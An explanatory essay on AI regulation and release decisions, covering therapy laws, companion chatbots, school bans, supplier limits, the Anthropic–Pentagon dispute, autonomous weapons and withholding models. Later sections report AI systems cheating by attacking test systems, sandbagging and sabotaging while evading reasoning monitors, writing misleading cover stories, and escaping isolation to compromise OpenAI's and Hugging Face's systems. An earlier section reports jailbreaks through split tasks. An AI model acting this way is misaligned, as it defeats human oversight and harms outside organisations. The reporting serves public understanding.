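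### AI therapy in Illinois

Illinois restricted AI therapy in August 2025 with the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. Nobody may provide or advertise therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but they need the client's written consent if the software records or transcribes sessions. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

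The Illinois act mostly seems not to cover general chatbots. It defines therapy broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, which arguably includes comforting a depressed user. But it exempts publicly available self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". A provider can argue that its chatbot is self-help material, though a court might doubt that a personal conversation counts as "material". The law firm HeplerBroom advises companies offering AI for self-help not to claim that they provide therapy, and warns that the act protects Illinois residents wherever the provider is based.

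How a company describes its product therefore matters a great deal. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the therapy app Ash had blocked users in Illinois, while the company behind another app, Earkick, had dropped medical terms and begun describing it as a chatbot for self-care. Nevada's law, also from 2025, focuses even more on labels, since it forbids companies to represent that an AI system can provide mental health care. Utah's law instead lets mental health chatbots operate if they tell users that they aren't human, and it restricts what companies can do with users' data.

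Evidence on AI therapy is mixed. In a 2025 trial, Michael Heinz and colleagues gave about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders access to Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, and put the others on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms among the users with depression had fallen by 51% on average, considerably more than among those on the waiting list. But it is easier to show a benefit over a waiting list than over another treatment, and the researchers monitored the conversations for safety, which the makers of a cheap app wouldn't do.

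In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues tested how language models and commercial therapy chatbots respond to people in a crisis. When a user wrote that they had lost their job and asked about tall bridges in New York, one therapy chatbot expressed sympathy and then gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge. Newer models probably handle that question better, but a good answer to a well-known test question is weak evidence of how a model will respond in a conversation that goes on for weeks.

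The Illinois act could push people from more carefully tested chatbots to less tested ones. A company that tests a chatbot in a trial like Therabot's and then advertises it as therapy breaks the law unless a licensed professional conducts the sessions, while a company can still offer a general chatbot that it doesn't advertise as therapy. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT, a general chatbot, that showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Supporters of the act can reply that people trust a chatbot more when a company sells it as a therapist, and that the act stops companies from doing so. No one appears to have measured whether people in Illinois now get more human therapy, turn to general chatbots or go without help.

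### Companion chatbots and toys

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. In October 2025, after several families had sued it, among them a mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It first limited their chats to two hours a day. They could still create stories and videos with the characters. The company said it would estimate users' ages from their behaviour and ask for further proof where necessary.

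The company's decision went further than the law required. California's companion chatbot law, signed that month, lets minors keep using these products. Operators have to remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI, take measures against sexual content, and have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred children from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other dangerous behaviour, objecting that it might amount to a total ban for minors. The GUARD Act, introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, proposed such a ban, with compulsory age checks.

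The main drawback of a ban that covers only children is that companies must check adults' ages too. Teenagers can also easily avoid the checks by using a service that doesn't have them. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents, 72% of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once. A teenager shut out of Character.AI can give a false age or ask a general chatbot to play the same character. No one appears to have measured how many did so, or whether those who stopped were better off.

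Toys are easier to control because they are sold through shops. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that an AI teddy bear called Kumma had told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and had discussed sexual fetishes. Its maker, FoloToy, suspended sales, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. FoloToy resumed sales within weeks, after what it described as a safety review. In January 2026 the California state senator Steve Padilla introduced a bill for a four-year moratorium on toys with built-in companion chatbots. The case for a pause is stronger for these toys than for most chatbots, because young children lose little by playing with ordinary toys while researchers study the effects of talking ones.

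### Generative AI in schools

In September 2026, the two largest US school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced limits on students' use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

The Los Angeles school district blocked ChatGPT on its networks in December 2022, and New York City's district followed a month later. New York lifted its block after about four months, when its chancellor said that the district had overlooked the technology's potential. The blocks never covered students' own phones or home computers.

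The research gives the districts some support, but not for banning every use. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026) reports that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without one, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did far better still in practice, and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

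That result favours banning AI that gives answers but allowing AI that tutors. Such a rule is hard to enforce because teachers can see a chatbot on a classroom screen but can't see what a student did at home. Software marketed as detecting AI writing has wrongly flagged the work of many students, especially those writing in a second language. It is too early for evidence on the 2026 limits.

### Why some bans hold better than others

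| | Can others see the forbidden act? | Is a substitute at hand? | Who watches? | Did exceptions grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police face recognition | Rarely | Yes: other police forces and private networks | The police themselves, reporters and campaigners | Yes, in several places |
| Rite Aid | Partly: staff and suppliers know | Guards and ordinary cameras | The FTC, relying partly on the company's own certificate | No, but the company closed |
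| AI therapy in Illinois | Advertising yes, conversations no | Yes: general chatbots | A state licensing department | Broad from the start |
| Character.AI's limit on minors | Only by the company, which has to estimate ages | Yes: other chatbots | The company | No sign of it so far |
| AI in schools | In class yes, at home no | Yes: phones and home computers | Teachers | Too early, but New York's first ban ended within months |

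A close substitute weakens a ban only if it does the same harm. A Rite Aid guard who watches for known shoplifters can also accuse the wrong person, but one guard can't do so in 130 stores in one week. When an Austin detective sends a picture to police in Leander for a face recognition search, the suspect is subject to the same kind of software and the same risk of a false match. The detective may also know less about how reliable the match is.

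Exceptions grew most where the organisation subject to the ban could argue for them in public. Police chiefs can point to a murder that a face recognition search might help solve, while people whom a ban has protected from a false match don't know it and so can't testify. With face recognition, the people who go unseen seem to be mostly those a ban helps, although critics of bans say they are those a ban harms.

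Reporting requirements have had mixed results. San Francisco's five searches became public because the city's ordinance requires police to list their use of surveillance technology every year. New Orleans police had a similar duty but left out at least 34 arrests. A city could check such reports against records that its police don't control, such as a supplier's log of who received each alert. It can also forbid its police to buy face recognition, and compliance is easy to verify from contracts and invoices. But a ban on buying doesn't stop police from relying on another city's contract, as Austin's police did with Leander's.

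## Limits on use set by suppliers, and the case of weapons

A company that supplies an AI model can forbid uses that no law forbids while still releasing the model. It only has to change its terms of use, which apply to customers in every country where it sells. But those customers can often buy a similar model elsewhere.

### How suppliers enforce their limits

A supplier lists forbidden uses in its terms, trains the model to refuse requests for them, monitors accounts for misuse and cuts off offenders. Monitoring matters because users can get around a model's refusals. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. They had split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model they were testing security. Anthropic noticed and closed their accounts, but a few of the break-ins had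 already succeeded.

Refusals can also block customers who have good reasons to ask. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

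The table compares the general usage policies that three large suppliers had in force in late 2025.

| | Weapons | Surveillance | High-stakes decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No designing, producing or illegally acquiring weapons | No tracking people's location, emotions or communications without consent | A qualified person must review advice to consumers in fields such as law and health care |
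| OpenAI | No developing, buying or using weapons | No face recognition databases without consent, and no live identification in public for police | No automating them in sensitive areas "without human review" |
| Google | No rule on weapons as such, but no help with terrorism or illegal goods | No tracking or monitoring people "without their consent" | No automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights "without human supervision" |

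All three rely on a human check for high-stakes decisions, but none requires customers to show that their reviewers catch errors.

Suppliers can also loosen their limits without anyone's permission. OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, and dropped both promises in February 2025.

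### What a supplier can't see

A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can usually see the prompts and answers, but not how customers use the answers. Someone who asks a model to count the lorries in a satellite photograph may be planning a road or choosing where to bomb.

A supplier can see almost nothing of how its model is used on classified military networks. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, and can't alter a model or shut it down once it is in place there. The version for national security customers records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to them. Its limits on military use are therefore purely contractual. An Anthropic executive had to ask how a contractor had used Claude in a secret operation, which media reports identified as the January 2026 raid that captured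 Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it has even less control over how the model is used. People can run the model on their own computers, so the company has no account to close, and someone with modest skills can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The company can then restrict use only through the licence. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on one of them. Meta said the use was unauthorised but had no technical means of stopping it.

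### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its public terms. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

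In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

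Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company, even outside defence. In March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Lawfare reported no known case of the government designating an American company under either law before.

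OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance. In an internal memo that later leaked, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the agreed safeguards as "safety theater".

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts, because Congress assigned review under one of the laws to a particular appeals court, the D.C. Circuit.

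In August Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She also found that the company should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, and that it didn't meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk. The evidence of bad faith was strong. On 2 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic had become an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. But Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

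The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law behind it covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote "kill switch", but the majority replied that the company shapes how each new version behaves and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

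This reading is very broad, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress was concerned with deception and sabotage, and that Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Lin's ruling had set aside the first designation and barred the agencies that had carried out Trump's order from enforcing it, but the exclusion under the second law was still in force in late November. In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. By then the Pentagon had moved to other companies' models, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono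 deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The export-control orders against Anthropic in June were a separate matter.

### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is that elected authorities should decide how a country fights and what surveillance it allows. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Michael raised a practical objection, saying that Anthropic's leaders had offered to make exceptions if the department called them for permission in real time, which would be unworkable in combat. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

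Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This is a good answer to the objection that a company gains a veto by refusing to sell for one purpose, as long as the buyer can go to a competitor. If the company's model is the only one good enough, its refusal comes close to a veto.

Anthropic's two limits had different justifications. Its objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about irreducible harm. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet do this work reliably and that mistakes could have grave consequences. In his public statement, he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. The objection would therefore no longer apply if tests showed that Claude was reliable enough.

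Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was mainly about wrongful use, though the company also warned that Claude might by mistake collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. A model could combine these with other records into a detailed account of millions of people's lives, and a more accurate model would make the problem worse.

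The government's argument is stronger against the surveillance limit than against the weapons limit, because a developer knows better than almost anyone how its model fails but has no special authority on how much a state may watch its citizens. However, "all lawful uses" assumes that elected authorities have already set such limits. Congress has passed no general ban on autonomous weapons, and the main limit is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite itself, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

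Anthropic's refusal changed which company's models the Pentagon uses, but it did not make either use illegal. Only a law or a treaty could ban those uses for every supplier.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. After a person switches it on, it attacks whatever its sensors match to a target profile. That person doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when.

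In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. One ban would cover weapons whose effects users can't adequately understand, predict and explain, such as a drone that keeps changing its own targeting rules as it learns. The other would cover autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people.

The remaining weapons, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles, would be legal under certain conditions. States would restrict them to certain targets, such as military equipment, and limit where, for how long and on what scale the weapons operate. They would also keep the weapons away from civilians and make sure that a person could supervise them and switch them off in time. The limit on scale matters for supervision because an operator watching 200 drones that each choose a target in the same minute would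 have less than a third of a second for each choice.

The ban on unpredictable weapons concerns irreducible harm, though engineers could in principle satisfy it by making a weapon predictable. The ban on attacking people is also partly about errors, because a machine may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. But the ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to leaving a decision to kill to a machine, and that objection would remain even if better sensors prevented such errors.

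### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. In October 2026 a group of 50 states called for formal negotiations. They wanted experts to meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

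Support for a binding agreement was broad, but the number of countries depends on what is counted. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 in favour and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The ICRC counted more than 70 that supported starting negotiations, which is a better measure of how many would act now.

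The review conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final text, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that after an all-night session, states agreed only to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Any party can still block the result, so this forum looks unlikely to produce a binding treaty soon.

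Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states joined the landmine treaty but have since left, citing the threat from Russia.

### The case against a treaty

Opponents say existing law is enough. Armies must already distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid attacks that would do disproportionate harm to civilians, whatever weapon they use. The US largely favours letting each state apply this law through its own controls. But the law requires commanders to judge an attack before they launch it, and they can hardly judge it if they don't know what the weapon will strike. Existing rules don't specify how much commanders must know.

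The US also argued in earlier UN talks that autonomy could save civilians, for example if a weapon aims more precisely than a frightened soldier. If evidence supported this, it would be a good reason to allow some of these weapons, though it wouldn't address the objection that a machine should never decide to kill a person.

Verification is the hardest problem. A drone that waits for a person's approval to attack and one that doesn't can differ only in software, so an inspector who examines a drone can't tell how it will operate later. States could require tamper-resistant records of who approved each attack, but few armies would show them to an enemy. States that oppose a ban can reasonably fear that they would comply while a rival cheated.

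### Blinding lasers

The same convention did once ban a weapon before armies used it widely. In 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a laser that could damage people's eyes from a distance, and the United States was also developing laser weapons. In October that year states agreed to prohibit laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The ban took effect in 1998, and armies haven't widely adopted such weapons.

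The ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspections either, so a ban doesn't necessarily fail for lack of verification. It is also narrow, since armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Like the EU's rules on sexual deepfakes, the treaty combines its ban with a duty, which here is to take feasible precautions against blinding people with those lasers.

The ICRC's proposal does the same, but states would have to give up much more to accept it. Few armies depended on blinding lasers in 1995, while autonomous functions are already in use on the battlefield. They are especially valuable in drones, because jamming the radio link doesn't stop a drone that no longer needs its operator.

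## Deciding whether to withhold a model

A supplier can enforce a limit on one use only if it can tell that use apart from the others. With hacking it often can't, because defenders and attackers need the same skill from the model. When OpenAI limited the hacking abilities of its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged that this would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The developer of a general-purpose model therefore has to decide whether to release the model at all and, if so, to whom.

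### From test results to a release decision

The developer starts by measuring what the model can do with its safeguards switched off, because refusals reveal little about its ability. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since someone with better tools or more patience might get better results from the same model.

The developer then compares the result with a threshold it set in advance. OpenAI's highest rating for hacking ability is "Critical", and its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach it. The model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't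 rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it tightened its controls without waiting for proof. That is a sensible response to an uncertain result, because tightening controls unnecessarily does much less harm than leaving a dangerous model without them. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical.

The developer next needs to know how often determined people get past the safeguards, and whether the model stays within the limits people set for it.

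Only then can the developer choose between full release, restricted release and withholding. Full release makes sense if the safeguards hold up against anonymous users. If they don't, but the danger comes from users, the developer can release the model only to organisations it has checked. Checking customers does little about a model that might misbehave on its own, so the developer may have to withhold such a model from everyone.

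Restricted release can also give defenders a head start. Suppose vetted organisations use a new model to find 2,000 serious flaws in common software and fix 100 of them a week. After 13 weeks, 700 flaws remain. If a rival starts selling a similar model to the public after only four weeks, attackers will be able to look for the 1,600 flaws that remain. The value of a head start therefore depends on how fast defenders work and how far ahead of its rivals the developer is.

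### What companies must do when the risk is too high

At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Their own rules are mostly less firm. The table compares the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's Frontier Safety Framework as of September 2025, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

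| | What the developer has to show | What follows if it can't | Who decides | Allowance for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Why the benefits of its models justify the risks, in a report every three to six months | No automatic stop, but it would "strongly consider pausing" | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Yes, with approval from the board and a trust |
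| OpenAI | That safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | No deployment and, for Critical models, no further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | Yes: it may "adjust" its requirements |
| Google | That safeguards reduce the risk from each dangerous capability to an acceptable level | No general release | An internal governance body | Yes: its adoption of the rules may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
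| EU code | That the risk meets criteria the company set in advance, with a safety margin | The company may not proceed until it has made the risk acceptable, if necessary by withholding, restricting or recalling the model | The company, which reports to the Commission's AI Office | None in this step |

Anthropic's rules have changed the most. It had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

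Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it can match them.

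That leaves out the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive. Anthropic could still choose to pause, but it hasn't promised to. If it goes ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks, it has to explain the comparison in its report and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. An honest conditional promise may be better than a firm one the company would abandon under pressure, but outsiders can no longer tell which test result would lead Anthropic to withhold a model.

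OpenAI's exception is narrower. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that the company might change its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

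All these exceptions depend on marginal risk, which is the danger one company's model adds to the existing danger. Suppose four companies sell models that are equally useful to terrorists, and together these create a 4% yearly chance of a catastrophe. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorists use another, and the chance stays close to 4%. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds almost nothing, even though the four models together create the whole risk.

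Pointing to rivals' models is a much weaker argument for release when a company's own model might cause a catastrophe by itself. If each of four models has an independent 1% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does is about 3.9%, and withholding one model lowers it to about 3%. A company worried about its own model's behaviour therefore can't excuse a release by pointing to its rivals. None of the three companies clearly makes this distinction in its exception.

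Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU code, which requires them to judge whether a model's risks are acceptable and makes no exception for what rivals do. But each company writes its own criteria and can make them loose enough that it never needs an exception. OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and says that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. It could reach different answers about the same model under the two documents.

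Independent reviewers have found companies' safety frameworks weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a stated capability level at which the company would pause development.

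### GPT-2: a staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI made the first widely publicised decision to withhold a language model, GPT-2. The model continued whatever text a user gave it, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI first published a version about a twelfth of the full size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how convincing the model's text was and how well software could detect it.

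Most of the harms people feared from GPT-2 didn't occur. In November 2019 OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though some could have gone unnoticed because convincing fake text is hard to spot. That October, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, had used GPT-2 to write 1,001 public comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and volunteers did no better than chance at telling them from human ones. Weiss told officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

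Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. They were right about this model, but people later used stronger models for propaganda, fake reviews and spam on a large scale. The public lost little from the delay, and researchers gained some time. But the delay could only have kept the ability from others for a short while. In August 2019, before OpenAI had released the full model, two computer science graduates announced that they had reproduced it with about $50,000 of computing.

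### Claude Mythos Preview: a head start for defenders

Anthropic had much firmer evidence of risk in April 2026 than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI had mostly predicted what people might do with GPT-2, while Claude Mythos Preview had already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws during Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic gave the model first to partners such as Apple and Microsoft, whose software runs on a large share of the world's computers, so the benefit extends beyond the organisations with access. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small hospital without access to Mythos is safer too. But probably nobody in the programme is checking the hospital's obscure booking software, which an attacker with a similar model could search for flaws just as easily.

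Anthropic's partners had less than three months before the public could buy Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded model of the same class, and about five months before OpenAI released Astra. That is a short time for an organisation that needs months to test and install a repair.

### Astra: rated "Critical" and released

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) described "critical" as a level at which models are unsafe. Nine months later, OpenAI released a model with that rating. On 17 November 2026, it launched two more models rated critical for hacking, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

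OpenAI could do this because its rating describes what a model can do before safeguards. Under its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI also scored each model's risk with safeguards in place, and could deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower. The 2025 version dropped that score. OpenAI must now apply stronger safeguards to a model rated Critical, including during development, and can release the model only if it judges them sufficient.

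OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) considers the risks of people misusing the Astra model and of the model acting without permission. To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added filters and account monitoring, and applied stricter limits to users it considered high-risk. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

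That cuts the failures by almost four-fifths, but 8.5% is still high for one layer of defence. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, somebody who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI is relying on its filters and monitoring to catch most of the requests that the model doesn't refuse. It also sold most customers a restricted version of the model, keeping the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers and later for approved defenders.

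To test whether its models would act without permission, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard security tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra also runs under monitors that read its written reasoning and can stop it.

This evidence is encouraging, but another of OpenAI's findings makes it harder to trust. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests where Astra was told to hide, and that it breaks rules less often overall. Even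 so, the monitors are a weaker backup than they were for the previous model, and OpenAI released Astra anyway.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 1 December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken into its hardest simulated company network. The institute said this supported the Critical rating. It ran the tests with the safeguards off and nobody defending the network, so the result confirms how dangerous the ability is but doesn't show whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough. So far OpenAI has mostly judged that itself. It does sometimes decide not to release a model, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra between these two releases, though over alignment rather than hacking.

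### Staff who doubt that release will ever be safe

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills for her November report. They said many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. In internal tests, these models had become difficult and perhaps impossible to contain. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, but others doubt it.

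An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can test the models they describe. But their account fits what OpenAI has published about Astra's reasoning, and METR also found Anthropic's evidence too weak to rule out misalignment. It is much less certain whether these models can ever be safe to release. The main worry with Mythos Preview was misuse, which a better filter can reduce, but a filter helps much less if the model can fool its testers. Neither company told Mills what evidence would be enough to justify releasing such a model.

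### What withholding leaves undone

A company that withholds a model from customers may still run it internally, and withholding it does not prevent harm from that internal use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July 2026 the company's models, one of them unreleased, got around the controls meant to isolate them during an internal security test. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

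Internal use can also reveal problems while few people are exposed to them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on a task for long periods. Limited use by staff revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on those failures. This is a good reason to use a model internally before releasing it, provided that the company contains it well.

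OpenAI has paused some of its own development more than once since the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for the latest models it planned to deploy. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

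In November, OpenAI set out its new procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Under the August rules, an alert could take 30 minutes to reach staff, who then had another 30 to rule out a false alarm, so a model might have kept running for an hour. The faster shutdown is an improvement only if somebody gives the order promptly.

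Models must also pass a review before staff can use them, and again before release. OpenAI wants these decisions to rest on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning. It acknowledges that safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power are still an aspiration. Deciding earlier makes sense when the danger begins before release, but a company has at least as much reason to approve its own training run as its own product.

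Withholding also concentrates power. Some of Mills's sources favour keeping the strongest models inside the leading companies and selling only products built with them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, warns that a company could then use its models to speed up its own research and pull far ahead without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic recommends that, once models can automate research, developers should have controls that stop even their chief executives from getting round internal limits on use. But it recommends this for the whole industry and doesn't promise to do it alone.

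The law is also weaker for models that a company hasn't released. The AI Act mostly applies once a company has put a model on the market, and it exempts earlier research, testing and development. Its explanatory text also excludes models that a company uses purely internally, if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. California's law on frontier AI reaches further, because it requires large developers to summarize for the state any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

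The EU may soon test these limits. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. That would be odd, since the agents broke into systems that belonged to other organisations and were not part of any experiment.

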